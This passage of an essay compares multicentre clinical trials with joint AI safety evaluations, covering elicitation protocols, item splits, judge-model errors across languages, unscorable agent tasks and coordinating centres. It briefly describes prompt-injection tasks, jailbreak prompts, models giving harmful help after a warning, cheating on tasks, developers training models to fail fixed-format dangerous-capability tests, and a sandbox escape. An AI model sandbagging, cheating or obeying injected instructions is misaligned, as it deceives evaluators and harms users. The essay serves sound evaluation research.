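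Trial investigators face a milder version of this problem when patients need different doses. The protocol can let doses vary as long as it specifies how doctors adjust them. Evaluators can similarly standardise how they search for a good prompt, rather than the prompt itself. UK AISI has done this across its own teams to make their elicitation experiments more comparable.

### What the 2026 guidance recommends

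By February 2026 the members of the Network had agreed that the choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says evaluators should state that purpose before testing. Depending on the purpose, they may test the model at its best or under the conditions they expect in real use.

In its July 2026 guidance, NAAIMES separates scoring outputs from generating them. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders. Evaluators should standardise generation, including prompt formats and inference settings, only as far as their purpose requires. An evaluator testing whether one prompt works better for a particular model should keep the prompts and settings constant, while one testing what a model can do should look for conditions that bring out its best performance.

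Under this rule, the three SQuAD scores are all legitimate, but they measure different things. The rule would have covered only half of the fault on GSM8K, because the parser is part of scoring but the token limit is part of generation, where the guidance leaves evaluators more freedom. Sites that want comparable results have to agree on such limits explicitly.

For elicitation, NAAIMES recommends dividing the items into three separate sets. Evaluators use an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items to experiment by hand. They compare prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items. The remaining 20–30% form the evaluation set, which nobody should look at until tuning is finished. These shares are a starting point, and an evaluator with many items can use a smaller share for tuning.

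Suppose a team tries 20 equally good prompts, once each on the same 25 items. If a model's score on an item varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 30 points, as assumed earlier, each prompt's average will vary by about 6 points by chance. The best of the 20 will look about 11 points better than it is. Running the winning prompt on new items removes that advantage but leaves fewer items for the final score. An evaluator with 100 items keeps only about 25 for that score, and with an item standard deviation of 40 points, the uncertainty from the choice of items doubles from 4 points to 8.

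Sites that tune separately also need to divide the items in the same way. If each site makes its own random split, some of one site's evaluation items will be in another site's tuning set. Once the sites exchange prompts, each site's final test will include items that were used to tune those prompts.

The Network drew on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. CAISI, part of the American standards agency NIST, released it as a draft in January 2026. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft is broader than the Network's guidance, which does not cover interpreting results.

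The two documents are close on protocols. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) names four design principles in the American draft: comparability, external validity (resemblance to real use), cost control and performance optimisation. NAAIMES adopts the first three as principles. It treats performance optimisation, which it calls elicitation, as a separate stage with more specific instructions.

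Both documents let evaluators weigh the number of runs against the cost. The Princeton researchers, who had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, wanted the draft to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They ran each task five times. An agent that always fails the same tasks may have the same average score as one that fails unpredictably, but only the first agent's failures can be targeted and repaired. Repeated runs are even more useful in a joint evaluation, because without them a site cannot easily tell how much of the difference between its results and another site's is due to chance.

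### A two-part protocol

Sites can use both a fixed prompt and free elicitation if they have the resources for both. In METR's (2024) example protocol, a single evaluator carries out elicitation on development tasks, then runs the test tasks with a set token budget and number of runs. A joint version for four sites and 400 items could work as follows.

1. The coordinating centre divides the items once for everybody, into 4 exploratory, 296 tuning and 100 evaluation items, and registers the plan.
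2. Each site rehearses the fixed set-up on exploratory and tuning items. The sites read the transcripts and exchange code until the parser and limits work everywhere.
3. Each site runs the 100 evaluation items five times with the same prompts, tools, limits and scoring.
4. Each site receives the same elicitation budget, say ten working days and 1,000 attempts at tuning items. It may change the prompts, tools and scaffold, and at the end it files its chosen configuration with the centre.
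5. Each site runs that configuration five times on the 100 evaluation items, with the same scoring and token limit as before.

The staff who do the elicitation must not see the outputs of the fixed run, or they will know the evaluation items before they start tuning. This is partly why the protocol includes a rehearsal, which lets the sites find most of their bugs without opening the evaluation set.

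The token limit has to cover everything a site does in one attempt. A site that generates five answers and keeps the best must fit all five within the limit. Otherwise, a site that used more computing power would appear to have found a better technique. Any limit may still be too low to show what a well-funded attacker could achieve, so the sites should report the limit with the score.

Imagine that the four sites obtained these success rates:

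| Site | Fixed run (%) | Free run (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 60 | 8 |
| B | 50 | 57 | 7 |
| C | 53 | 71 | 18 |
| D | 41 | 49 | 8 |

Site D scores low in both runs but gains as much as A and B. Its elicitation is probably fine, and something in its set-up, such as a program missing from the sandbox, is lowering both scores. Comparing the two runs at the same site removes much of this effect, as comparing patients within one hospital does in a trial. Site C started level with A and B, so its higher score in the free run probably comes from a technique that they missed. If another site runs C's configuration and also gets about 70%, the technique works. With free runs alone, D would have looked like a weak team, and C's higher score could have come from a difference in its set-up.

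The four free runs average 59%, which is a poor guide to what the model can do. Site C's result is a better guide.

### Cost, gaming and obsolescence

This protocol is expensive. The fixed runs take 2,000 attempts, the free runs another 2,000 and the tuning up to 4,000, not counting the rehearsal. A single site with one fixed prompt would need 500. If an attempt costs $5, the protocol costs up to $40,000, compared with $2,500 for the single site, excluding salaries. NAAIMES says it is still an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

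The sites could cut this total by more than half and keep the main benefits. The fixed run is mostly for exposing differences between sites, and running each item twice may be enough for that. The chance error in the difference between two sites would rise from 1.9 to 3.0 points, but the sites would still usually detect a gap like the 6.5 points on GSM8K. If only two of the four sites also did the elicitation, the total would fall to 3,800 attempts.

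AISI reports that the French institute INESIA recommends starting with lightweight testing to see whether there is a reason to go deeper. Sites could save effort by running the fixed part first and eliciting only if the score looks worrying, but for dangerous capabilities this is risky if the light test is a single fixed prompt. A low score may mean that the prompt was poor, and the sites would then skip elicitation when they need it most.

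Gaming is a much more serious problem for AI evaluations than for medical trials. A manufacturer can't make a drug work better by reading the trial protocol, but a developer who knows the prompts and the type of task can train a model for them. Corporate Compliance Insights describes a NIST draft that warns of this as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that becomes a target can stop being a good measure. In tests of dangerous abilities, the developer may prefer a low score and could train the model to refuse or fail when given the fixed format.

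Free elicitation offers some protection, because a developer cannot prepare for prompts that do not exist yet. If a model has learned to fail only in the fixed format, the free runs should show unusually large gains. A bad fixed prompt would have the same effect, so a large gain is a reason to investigate rather than proof of gaming.

Sites can also publish the rules and keep the items secret. NIST (2026) has started a programme like this, in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data they have not seen, with common metrics and scoring. If even the plan has to stay confidential, the sites can publish a hash of it, a short code calculated from the text that does not reveal it but would no longer match if anyone altered a word. When the sites release the plan after the evaluation, outsiders can recalculate the code and confirm that the plan has not changed. None of this works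 against a developer that is also a site, because it needs the prompts and items to run the test.

Finally, protocols for AI models go out of date quickly. The 2024 pilot covered three benchmarks and took parts of two months. Its instructions to reason step by step already look dated, since many newer models do this without being told and evaluators use a setting to choose the amount of reasoning. A protocol that took a year to negotiate could be out of date before its first use.

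Sites can limit the damage by separating the lasting parts of the protocol from those that change with each model. The split of the items, the stopping rules and the procedure for amendments can often stay the same from one model to the next. Prompts, tools and token limits can go into an annex that the sites revise for each new model under a new version number. Whenever they revise it, they should run the old and new versions on the same older model, so that they do not mistake a change in the test for progress in AI. The elicitation part should need less revision, because it sets a budget and a procedure rather than specific wording. Sites still have to replace saturated items. On GSM8K, Llama solved about 19 problems in 20, so a better model could score only slightly higher.

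## Shared rules for records and scoring

Two hospitals can follow the same protocol and still produce data that researchers can't combine. If one counts any sudden weakness as a stroke and the other counts only strokes confirmed by a brain scan, their stroke rates will differ even if their patients do equally well. Trials address this by having staff at every hospital fill in the same fields for each patient on a case report form, usually electronic, that has one definition for each outcome.

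The form also has one set of codes for why data are missing. An empty box for blood pressure could mean that the nurse forgot to measure it, the machine was broken or the patient was too ill to come. The last reason matters most, because leaving out the sickest patients makes a treatment look better than it is. Software checks entries as staff type them and flags problems such as a date of birth after the date of the visit. Data managers then ask the hospital to clarify the entry, without suggesting an answer. They lock the database once they have settled all such queries.

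### The record of one test run

The AI equivalent is the log of each attempt at each item. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record the transcripts, the settings, the provider and the exact version of the code, and to label each run as debugging, development or final. The table applies this to the imaginary cybersecurity evaluation and adds a reason for exclusion, which a trial would also record.

| Field | Example | Problem if it is missing |
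|---|---|---|
| Model version and provider | One dated version on the developer's own service | A compressed copy may pass for the real model |
| Code version | An identifier for the exact state of the code | Nobody knows which runs used a faulty parser |
| Settings | Prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, token limit | Other sites cannot repeat the run |
| Purpose of the run | Final | Debugging runs end up in the average |
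| Full transcript | Every prompt, command and output | Nobody can rescore the attempt |
| Judge's transcript | Judge model's version, rubric, reasoning and score | A change of judge looks like a change in the tested model |
| Outcome | Two points out of three | There is nothing to analyse |
| Reason for exclusion | None, or a code for a sandbox fault | Sites drop different attempts without anyone noticing |

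The full transcripts take up the most space but are the most useful part of the record. If the sites later find that they understood the rubric differently, they can rescore the transcripts, whereas with only the scores they would have to repeat the runs.

Even a simple field, such as the reason for exclusion, needs careful definition. CAISI uses language models to search transcripts for known kinds of cheating, and separately flags cases in which cheating led directly to a solution. Suppose a model succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts and cheats in 12, but only 4 of those 12 succeed, all through cheating. A site that excludes all 12 attempts reports 46 successes in 88, or 52%, while a site that counts the 4 successes as failures reports 46 in 100, or 46%.

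### Ten languages and one judge model

The Network's second joint exercise tested shared scoring rules on a large scale. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute ran two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts per language: 251 jailbreaking attempts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions; 148 prompts on privacy; and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime.

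A third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Staff at the participating institutes then judged the answers in their own languages, using an annotation guide from Singapore. When a human and the judge model disagreed, the human's verdict counted. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and the rates were slightly lower in most languages than in English.

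The judge model disagreed with the humans on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). Most often, the tested model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help, and the judge model had accepted the answer because of the warning.

Even a low rate of disagreement can hide a serious weakness. Japan's institute published detailed counts for 400 answers from each model:

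| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to humans | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, unacceptable according to the judge model too | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable according to humans | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Acceptable according to the judge model | 89.8% | 97.3% |

For Model 2, the judge model and the humans agreed in 95% of cases on whether the answer was acceptable, but the judge model accepted 19 of the 30 answers that the humans had rejected. It never rejected an answer that the humans had accepted. The Japanese team therefore saw promise in it as a screening tool, but that seems generous for a safety test. People could trust its rejections but would still have to check every answer it accepted.

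Evaluators can correct for a lenient judge model if they know how lenient it is. NAAIMES mentions prediction-powered inference, in which the judge model scores every answer and humans score a random sample. The evaluators then adjust the judge model's overall rate by the average difference between its scores and the human scores in that sample. For Model 1, the judge model's rate was ten points too high. If humans had scored only 100 of the 400 answers, the corrected rate would typically have been off by about 2.6 points, compared with 3.5 points for an estimate from the 100 human scores alone. The correction has to be estimated from answers in the same language and to the same kind of prompt, because the judge model's leniency varied with both.

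The human scores also had problems. Annotators could see the judge model's verdict before giving their own, which may have swayed them and increased agreement with the model. The institutes added a "not applicable" label during the exercise. In Korean, four reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes one changed their mind on a second reading.

The teams interpreted the guide differently. In most languages, human annotators rejected answers that gave harmful help after a warning. The Cantonese annotator accepted one that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure, because the guide seemed to require accepting answers that included a warning, a rule the annotator found questionable. On another prompt, about disabling copyright protection, the English and French answers were similar in content, but the French annotator thought the answer gave enough detail to act on and the English annotator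 did not.

Some prompts changed meaning between countries. One Cantonese test asked about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the annotators applied Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright expired in 2016. In Malay, a prompt about forging someone's handwriting became one about copying it, which sounds more innocent. Vij and colleagues estimate that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers, which leaves up to a fifth that came from the people scoring them.

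The teams also covered different prompts. For Cantonese and Farsi, they translated only part of the set, which left out the jailbreaking prompts. Since the models did worst on jailbreaking, an overall score in either language would look better than one based on the full set.

It is also unclear what the published disagreement rates count. The summary gives a rate of 8.3% for French, but the French institute's own chapter reports that humans and the judge model agreed on acceptability 97% of the time. The chapter also reports that they disagreed about 8% of the time on whether the answer was a refusal, for two of the three datasets. The summary figure may therefore include disagreements about refusals, but its definition mentions only cases in which the two evaluations "differ".

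### Agents, leaks and fraud

The Network published the results of its third exercise in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's tests of fraud and leaks, which were separate from the cybersecurity tests and used 156 tasks in each of nine languages.

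The tasks were of three types. In 93 of them, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In 38, the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. The other 25 were harmless requests that an agent could easily handle badly, such as posting tweets from a file when one of them contains a password. The tools were simulations, so no agent could send real money or messages.

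Singapore's institute ran each of two agents once in every language and sent the transcripts to the other institutes with detailed annotation guides. This time it kept the judge models' verdicts separate from the main annotation sheet.

| Model | Role | Result across languages |
|---|---|---|
| A, larger, closed | Agent | Passed about 33–57% of tasks |
| B, smaller, open | Agent | Passed about 14–35% of tasks |
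| C, larger, closed | Judge | Disagreed with humans on 15–36% of tasks |
| D, smaller, open | Judge | Disagreed with humans on 23–41% of tasks |

Disagreement was generally higher than in the multilingual exercise. The exercises used different tasks and models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the separate annotation sheets mattered. An agent's transcript is also harder to judge than a single answer. When an agent started on a malicious request and then stopped to ask the user a question, humans marked it as a fail for partly complying, while some judge models marked it as a pass because it had not finished the task.

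Some of the disagreement came from the instructions. The judge models, unlike the humans, could not mark a case "not applicable". They also had to infer whether a task was malicious, even though the organisers already knew. In one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. France's institute wrote an alternative prompt limited to how the agent had behaved. Giving the judge model information already in the record is an easy way to prevent such mistakes.

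An overall pass rate can look right even when the judge model is wrong about many of the tasks. Japan's institute compared one judge model with its own annotators, and its percentages for the better agent on the English tasks correspond to these counts:

| Type of task | Tasks | Passes according to humans | Passes according to the judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
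| Hidden malicious instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless request, easily mishandled | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| All | 156 | 88 | 88 |

Both totals give a pass rate of 56.4%, although the scores behind them must differ on at least 30 tasks. The judge model was too lenient about harmful requests and too strict about hidden instructions, and these errors would not have cancelled out with a different mix of tasks. France's institute also found a single pass rate extremely difficult to interpret, because a refusal passes a harmful task but fails a harmless one. Sites should therefore record each task's type and report results separately by type.

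### What the guides left open

Annotators had a general definition of harm but still disagreed about whether particular cases were malicious. They disagreed, for example, about whether unblocking a website is always unsafe and whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such questions for each task before the test.

They also differed in how readily they used "not applicable". Some preferred to choose pass or fail even when a technical fault made the outcome unclear. The guide was ambiguous about such cases. For harmless requests that an agent could easily mishandle, it listed a failure to operate the tools as a fail, but it also allowed "not applicable" when a technical failure made it impossible to tell whether the agent would have acted safely.

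This may explain why Japan's and Australia's figures differ for the weaker agent on those 25 tasks in English. Japan reports seven passes (28%) and Australia reports three (12%). Each agent ran only once in English, so the gap probably comes from the scoring rather than the agent. Australia's chapter names four tasks in which the agent stopped midway or its tools failed. If Japan's annotators passed those four, that would explain the whole gap.

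Translation introduced further differences. The institutes agreed to follow the normal programming habits of each language, so the same rule led to different choices. The Hindi team replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which is better known in India. Some translators changed a name in the task but not in the tool that had to find it, so the search failed. The Telugu team wrote the names in Telugu script in both places, but the agents sometimes turned them back into English letters, which also made the search fail.

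Such faults can make an agent look safer or less safe, depending on the task. In Farsi, both agents often began a harmful task but could not finish it because their tool calls failed. Canada's institute, which scored the Farsi results, expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A record marked only "fail" would not distinguish an agent that completed a fraud from one that tried but could not.

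After the exercise, Singapore AISI (2026) again reported that differing opinions about tasks and their context contributed to inconsistent scoring by humans and judge models. It then ran a further study of data leakage with South Korea's institute, using tasks from settings such as customer service and office work (Singapore AISI, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*).

### Unscorable cases

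The results of the 2025 exercise contain three different figures for the better agent's pass rate in English. The Farsi chapter gives 57.1%, the Korean chapter 59.53% and the French chapter 60%. Seah and colleagues do not explain the difference.

One possible cause is the treatment of "not applicable" cases. The official definition of the pass rate is passes divided by all tasks, so an unscorable case has the same effect as a fail. The disagreement rate leaves such cases out. If the agent passed 89 of the 156 tasks, its pass rate is 57.1%. If eight of the other tasks were unscorable and the French team left them out, the rate becomes 89/148, or 60.1%.

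The numbers are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The weaker agent's English pass rate is about 24% in all three chapters, so the explanation holds only if that agent had almost no unscorable cases in English. The teams could also have used different versions of the English annotations.

The Korean results are a clearer case. South Korea's institute reports that the weaker agent passed 22.41% of the fraud tasks and 18.37% of the leakage tasks in Korean. But no whole number of passes out of the 77 fraud tasks or 79 leakage tasks gives these percentages. They match 13 passes out of 58 and 9 out of 49, so the institute apparently left out 49 of the 156 tasks. It then averaged the two percentages to get 20.39%. Under the official definition, the same 22 passes out of 156 tasks give a rate of 14.1%.

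A six-point difference is large compared with some of the differences the exercise was meant to measure. For example, Singapore's institute found that the overall pass rate was only three points lower in Hindi than in English. Leaving out unscorable cases can even change which of two agents looks safer. Suppose agents X and Y each attempt 100 tasks. X passes 50 and fails 50, while Y passes 42, fails 28 and has 30 unscorable cases. Y's pass rate is 60% if the unscorable cases are left out and 42% if they are kept in the total, while X's is 50% either way.

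| Treatment of unscorable cases | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Count as fails | 50% | 42% |
| Leave out | 50% | 60% |
| Count as passes | 50% | 72% |

Leaving out the unscorable cases is reasonable if the faults are unrelated to how the agent would have behaved, for instance if a server went down at random. It is misleading if the agent tends to crash partway through harmful tasks, since it would probably have failed those. Trial analysts face the same problem with patients who drop out. Sites do not have to agree in advance on how to count these cases if they all report the numbers of passes, fails and unscorable cases, with a reason for each unscorable one. Anyone can then calculate all three rates. The results for Agent Y establish only that its pass rate is between 42% and 72%.

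### Secrecy and the three tiers

Complete records are the most useful for pooling but also the most dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain correct instructions for making one. Transcripts of a successful jailbreak show others how to repeat it. Hospitals can remove patients' names and still share most of their data, but evaluators often can't remove the sensitive part of a test without removing the test item itself.

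ISED recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for three audiences. The last column of the table applies these levels to a test of safeguards against cyberattacks.

| Tier | Audience | What it might receive |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Readers of papers, blog posts and talks | Scores with their uncertainty, an account of how evaluators wrote and checked the items, and an invented example |
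| Trusted actors | Governments, designated evaluation networks, independent oversight bodies | Sensitive items and full transcripts, under suitable controls |
| Developers | The company responsible for the model or system | The prompts that got past its safeguards, so that it can repair them |

Other sites in a joint evaluation would need second-tier access to read and rescore the transcripts. Government institutes in the Network easily fit ISED's description. A private auditor might not, and the sites would have to vet it before sending it anything hazardous.

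Even harmless items are worth keeping secret, since published ones may end up in a later model's training data. As a precaution, evaluators can put a unique piece of text, called a canary string, into published test files so that others can recognise the files. ISED considers it generally difficult to keep anything public out of training data. It proposes that evaluators always withhold part of a benchmark and compare scores on the published and unpublished parts.

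Suppose evaluators divide 400 items at random, publish 300 and withhold 100. A later model solves 85% of the published items and 65% of the withheld ones. Chance would typically produce a gap of about five points, so a gap of 20 strongly suggests that the model has trained on the published items or close copies of them. The 65% score is then the better estimate of its ability. Withholding a quarter of the items is enough to detect the problem in this example, but not to prevent it. ISED warns that developers can use released items to generate similar training material, so only withholding a large proportion substantially reduces the risk.

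The Network's multilingual exercise used existing public benchmarks, and its datasets are in a public online repository. This makes the exercise easy to repeat but less useful for testing later models. NIST's AITE programme instead runs tests on unseen data. Its first phase covers only three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results, PYMNTS reports.

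The third tier can conflict with the need to keep test items secret. A developer that receives a full transcript to repair a fault also receives the test item, and may train on it. Sites could send transcripts only for items they are ready to retire, and describe other faults in general terms. Items could still leak during testing, because every prompt to a model on the developer's own service passes through the developer's computers. Those items stay secret only if the developer agrees not to keep or use them.

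## The coordinating centre

Once every site keeps the same kind of record, someone has to collect the records, check them for mistakes and analyse them together. In a multicentre trial, this is the job of the coordinating centre, often a university department or research institute. Evaluators of AI models have given parts of this job to one another, but they do not yet have a coordinating centre.

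### The centre's work in a trial

The coordinating centre's work starts before the first patient enrols. In a trial on preventing cleft lip and palate, the data centre advises on the design, prepares the manuals and forms, and trains site staff, according to *Oral cleft prevention program (OCPP)*. Under its protocol (*Individualized hemodynamic optimization guided by indirect measurement of the respiratory exchange ratio*), a French surgery trial centrally trains the staff of all its hospitals to take a difficult breathing measurement in the same way.

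The centre usually also assigns patients to treatments. When a doctor enters a patient, the centre registers the patient before revealing the randomly chosen group, because a doctor who knew the next treatment in advance could save it for someone likely to do well. Registration also gives the centre a full list of patients, so a hospital cannot quietly drop one who died.

As the data arrive, the centre sends queries about missing or impossible entries. It also monitors the hospitals, traditionally by sending someone to each one to compare the entries with the patients' original files. In a British trial on pre-eclampsia, the central team makes this comparison for at least 10% of participants (*Placental growth fActor Repeat sampling for Reduction of adverse perinatal Outcomes*). Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, found little evidence that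 such visits are worth their cost. They wrote programs that let the centre check remotely for warning signs, such as appointments dated on public holidays, too many rounded numbers, or values suspiciously close to the average.

The centre analyses the results at the end of the trial. During a long trial, statisticians may also prepare interim results for a data monitoring committee, a group of experts who can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. CTTI (2025), an American initiative to improve trials, calls such a committee external if it is independent of the organisation responsible for the trial. FDA's draft *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* (2001) suggests at least three members, usually including a statistician, and excludes doctors who are enrolling patients in the trial. Nobody else should normally see the interim comparison, because a doctor who knew that the new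 drug was ahead might start recruiting different patients.

The law requires few trials to have a data monitoring committee. The FDA issued final guidance on these committees in 2006 and proposed a replacement in 2024, but its regulations required one only for certain emergency research, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials FDA Draft Guidance Released* (2024).

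### What the centre does not decide

The centre does much of the daily work, but other bodies hold most of the power.

| Body | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | Answers for the whole trial and chooses the hospitals |
| Steering committee | Designs the study, maintains its quality and writes the final report |
| Coordinating centre | Trains sites, assigns treatments, and collects, checks and analyses data |
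| Data monitoring committee | Reviews interim results and advises the sponsor |
| Ethics board | Judges whether the risks to patients are acceptable |
| Regulator | Authorises trials where the law requires it, and inspects them |

A sponsor can pay others to do any of its tasks, but under EMA's rules it keeps ultimate responsibility for the patients and the data. In a trial on treating newborns for opioid withdrawal, three coordinating centres share the work with the hospitals, while officials at the National Institutes of Health, which funds the trial, have the final say on whether it starts and continues (*Pragmatic, randomized, blinded trial to shorten pharmacologic treatment of newborns*).

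The right to inspect a hospital's records comes from a contract. The sponsor must get each hospital to agree to follow the protocol, keep the records and give monitors and auditors direct access to them. Each hospital also keeps control of the records it produces, so the central database is never the only copy.

An AI evaluation has no obvious sponsor. A government could take the role, and so could a developer, just as drug companies sponsor trials of their own drugs. If nobody does, the centre has no one to report a bad site to.

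### The blood samples from centre 2013

The Second European Stroke Prevention Study (ESPS2) tested the drugs aspirin and dipyridamole in 7,040 patients at 60 centres between 1989 and 1995. Inconsistent forms from centre 2013 made the study team suspicious, and in June 1992 it carried out a detailed statistical assessment of the centre's data. An audit followed in January 1993. By June 1993, blood tests had confirmed the fraud by showing that drug levels did not fit the prescribed doses and that the samples were mixtures of blood from a few people. The centre had entered 438 patients, most of them real people with the right disease, but the investigator had never given them the study drugs.

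de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, later asked whether software could have found the centre sooner. The analysts did not know which centre was the fraudulent one. They ran 838 statistical tests on each of the 60 centres, comparing it with all the others, and combined the results into one score per centre. Centre 2013 had the second most unusual data. Its patients' blood pressure barely varied, and none of them had reported a minor side effect. The software would have flagged it from May 1991, 13 months before the study team's own assessment. In the meantime the centre entered at least another 79 patients.

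This is impressive, but the analysis used cleaned data, and several of the researchers work for CluePoints, a company that specialises in such monitoring. The software also flagged four other centres. One of them, the most unusual centre of all, had done nothing wrong but had older, sicker patients. The other three only just crossed the 5% threshold, as about three of 60 centres would by chance alone. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate a centre, not to exclude it. De Viron and colleagues say that, in their experience, overt fraud is rare but sloppiness and poor training are common.

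They advise using the method only in trials with at least five sites. It can also miss a fault that affects more than a fifth of the data, and with four sites, one faulty site already supplies a quarter of the data.

### Checking the logs of AI evaluations

AI evaluations have few sites, but their coordinating centre would have an advantage that hospital trials lack, because every site can run the same items on the same model. Suppose four sites each run 100 items five times, and one site's sandbox lacks a program that ten of the items need. The other sites solve those ten in half of their attempts. The faulty site's overall score falls by only five points, which would go unnoticed because two sound sites could easily differ by nine under the variation assumed earlier. Comparing the sites item by item would expose the fault, because failing all 50 attempts at items that the other sites solve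 about half the time would almost never happen by chance.

The centre can make this comparison only if it receives results for each item. With full logs, it could also compare how many attempts ran out of tokens, how often the tools returned errors and how long the answers were. In the 2024 pilot, a low token limit partly explained Singapore's low first score in mathematics. Counting the answers cut off at the limit would probably have pointed to this problem straight away.

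The sites in the pilot compared scores and code directly. If sites do this while they are still testing, one that learns its score is lower than everyone else's may keep adjusting its set-up until the scores match, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence. A coordinating centre can avoid this by asking the site to check ten particular items without telling it what the others scored.

A data monitoring committee is harder to transfer to AI evaluations. The FDA points out that a committee may have no chance to contribute to a trial that finishes quickly. An automated evaluation may take days, and an agent that escapes its sandbox could do damage in minutes, so an automatic stop and a person on call would be more useful than a committee. A committee would better suit a human uplift study that lasts for weeks. It could tell the organisers to stop if participants were learning something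 too dangerous, without showing them which group was ahead.

### Who does this work now

Singapore's institute has come closest so far to acting as a coordinating centre, in the Network's 2025 exercise on agents. It led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the table compares its work there with that of a trial's coordinating centre.

| Duty in a trial | Agent exercise, fraud and leaks |
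|---|---|
| Training sites | Singapore wrote the annotation guides |
| Assigning treatment | Not needed, since both agents attempted the tasks in every language |
| Receiving data | Singapore had the transcripts because it had run the main tests |
| Querying anomalies | Australia, Japan and South Korea validated annotations |
| Monitoring sites | No documented role |
| Analysing | Singapore led, though institutes wrote chapters on their own languages |
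| Reporting to an independent committee | No documented role |

This part of the exercise differed from a multicentre trial mainly in who produced the data. In a trial, the hospitals treat the patients and the coordinating centre analyses the results. Here Singapore, the would-be centre, ran the main tests, while the other institutes mostly translated tasks and judged transcripts. France and South Korea ran some variations, but no other institute ran a full second set of tests to compare with Singapore's.

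The United Kingdom coordinates the Network, but this role differs from that of a trial's coordinating centre. In December 2025 the government described the role as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measurement (*Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). For 2026, UK AISI planned to lead the members in turning their shared lessons into detailed guidance. The first guide appeared in July, and the members intend to write more, especially on agents, according to AISI. These announcements do not mention collecting members' raw results, checking on sites or analysing data jointly. In February 2026, UK AISI still listed what evaluators should share as an open question.

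Outside government, Stanford AIMS, a laboratory for AI measurement, has a collection of AI systems' recorded answers to individual benchmark questions. In *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which the laboratory opened to entries from September to November 2026, participants submitted programs that predict whether a system answered a question correctly. The competition platform runs these programs on answers that the laboratory has never released. It is not evident that institutes or auditors contribute item-level results from their safety tests to this collection. The method could still be useful to a coordinating centre, because it lets outsiders analyse the data without obtaining a copy.

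### Who designs the tests and who runs them

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) examines how the Network divided the work in its three joint exercises. It codes each member's role in each exercise, which gives 29 records, since the United States did not take part in the third. Seven are blank because the report on the 2024 pilot named only its three leaders. The table shows the other 22.

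| Institute | Exercises with a documented role | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, United Kingdom (each) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan, United States (each) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| EU AI Office, France, South Korea (each) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada, Kenya (each) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In all eight cases where an institute led an exercise, or part of one, it also ran models in that exercise. Only five of the 14 other documented roles included running a model.

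Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what the evaluators test and how they score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and access to models that the tests depend on. They divide design authority into setting the rules, such as what counts as harm, and contributing content within rules that someone else set.

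Kenya's role shows why the distinction matters. In the multilingual exercise, its institute judged answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the agent exercise, it built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and annotated data, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. But the leading institute ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. Kenya had gained some say over the tests' content but had no documented ability to rerun them by itself.

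Kiswahili, Telugu and Hindi were among the languages in which the automated judges in that exercise were least reliable. The people best placed to notice the judges' mistakes therefore had the least control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues don't claim that the division of work caused the mistakes, and the records could not show whether it did.

Money alone does not explain the pattern, since Canada has no documented model runs either. Both countries may have chosen to specialise. The study relies on published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully and leave out some roles. The researchers count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so their conclusion that evaluators without infrastructure are less independent is partly true by definition, as they acknowledge.

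Even so, their proposal makes sense for statistical reasons as well as for fairness. They want each participant to have direct access to the models, lead at least one group of tasks, including its scoring, and be free to publish separately. If one institute runs everything, a fault in its set-up can go unnoticed even when many others help score the results.

### What a centre would add

The most immediate benefit of a coordinating centre would be a single analysis. The reports on the agent exercise gave three different pass rates for the same agent in English, possibly because institutes treated unscorable cases differently. A single team of statisticians working from the same set of records would have applied one rule to those cases, or at least published the pass rate under each rule.

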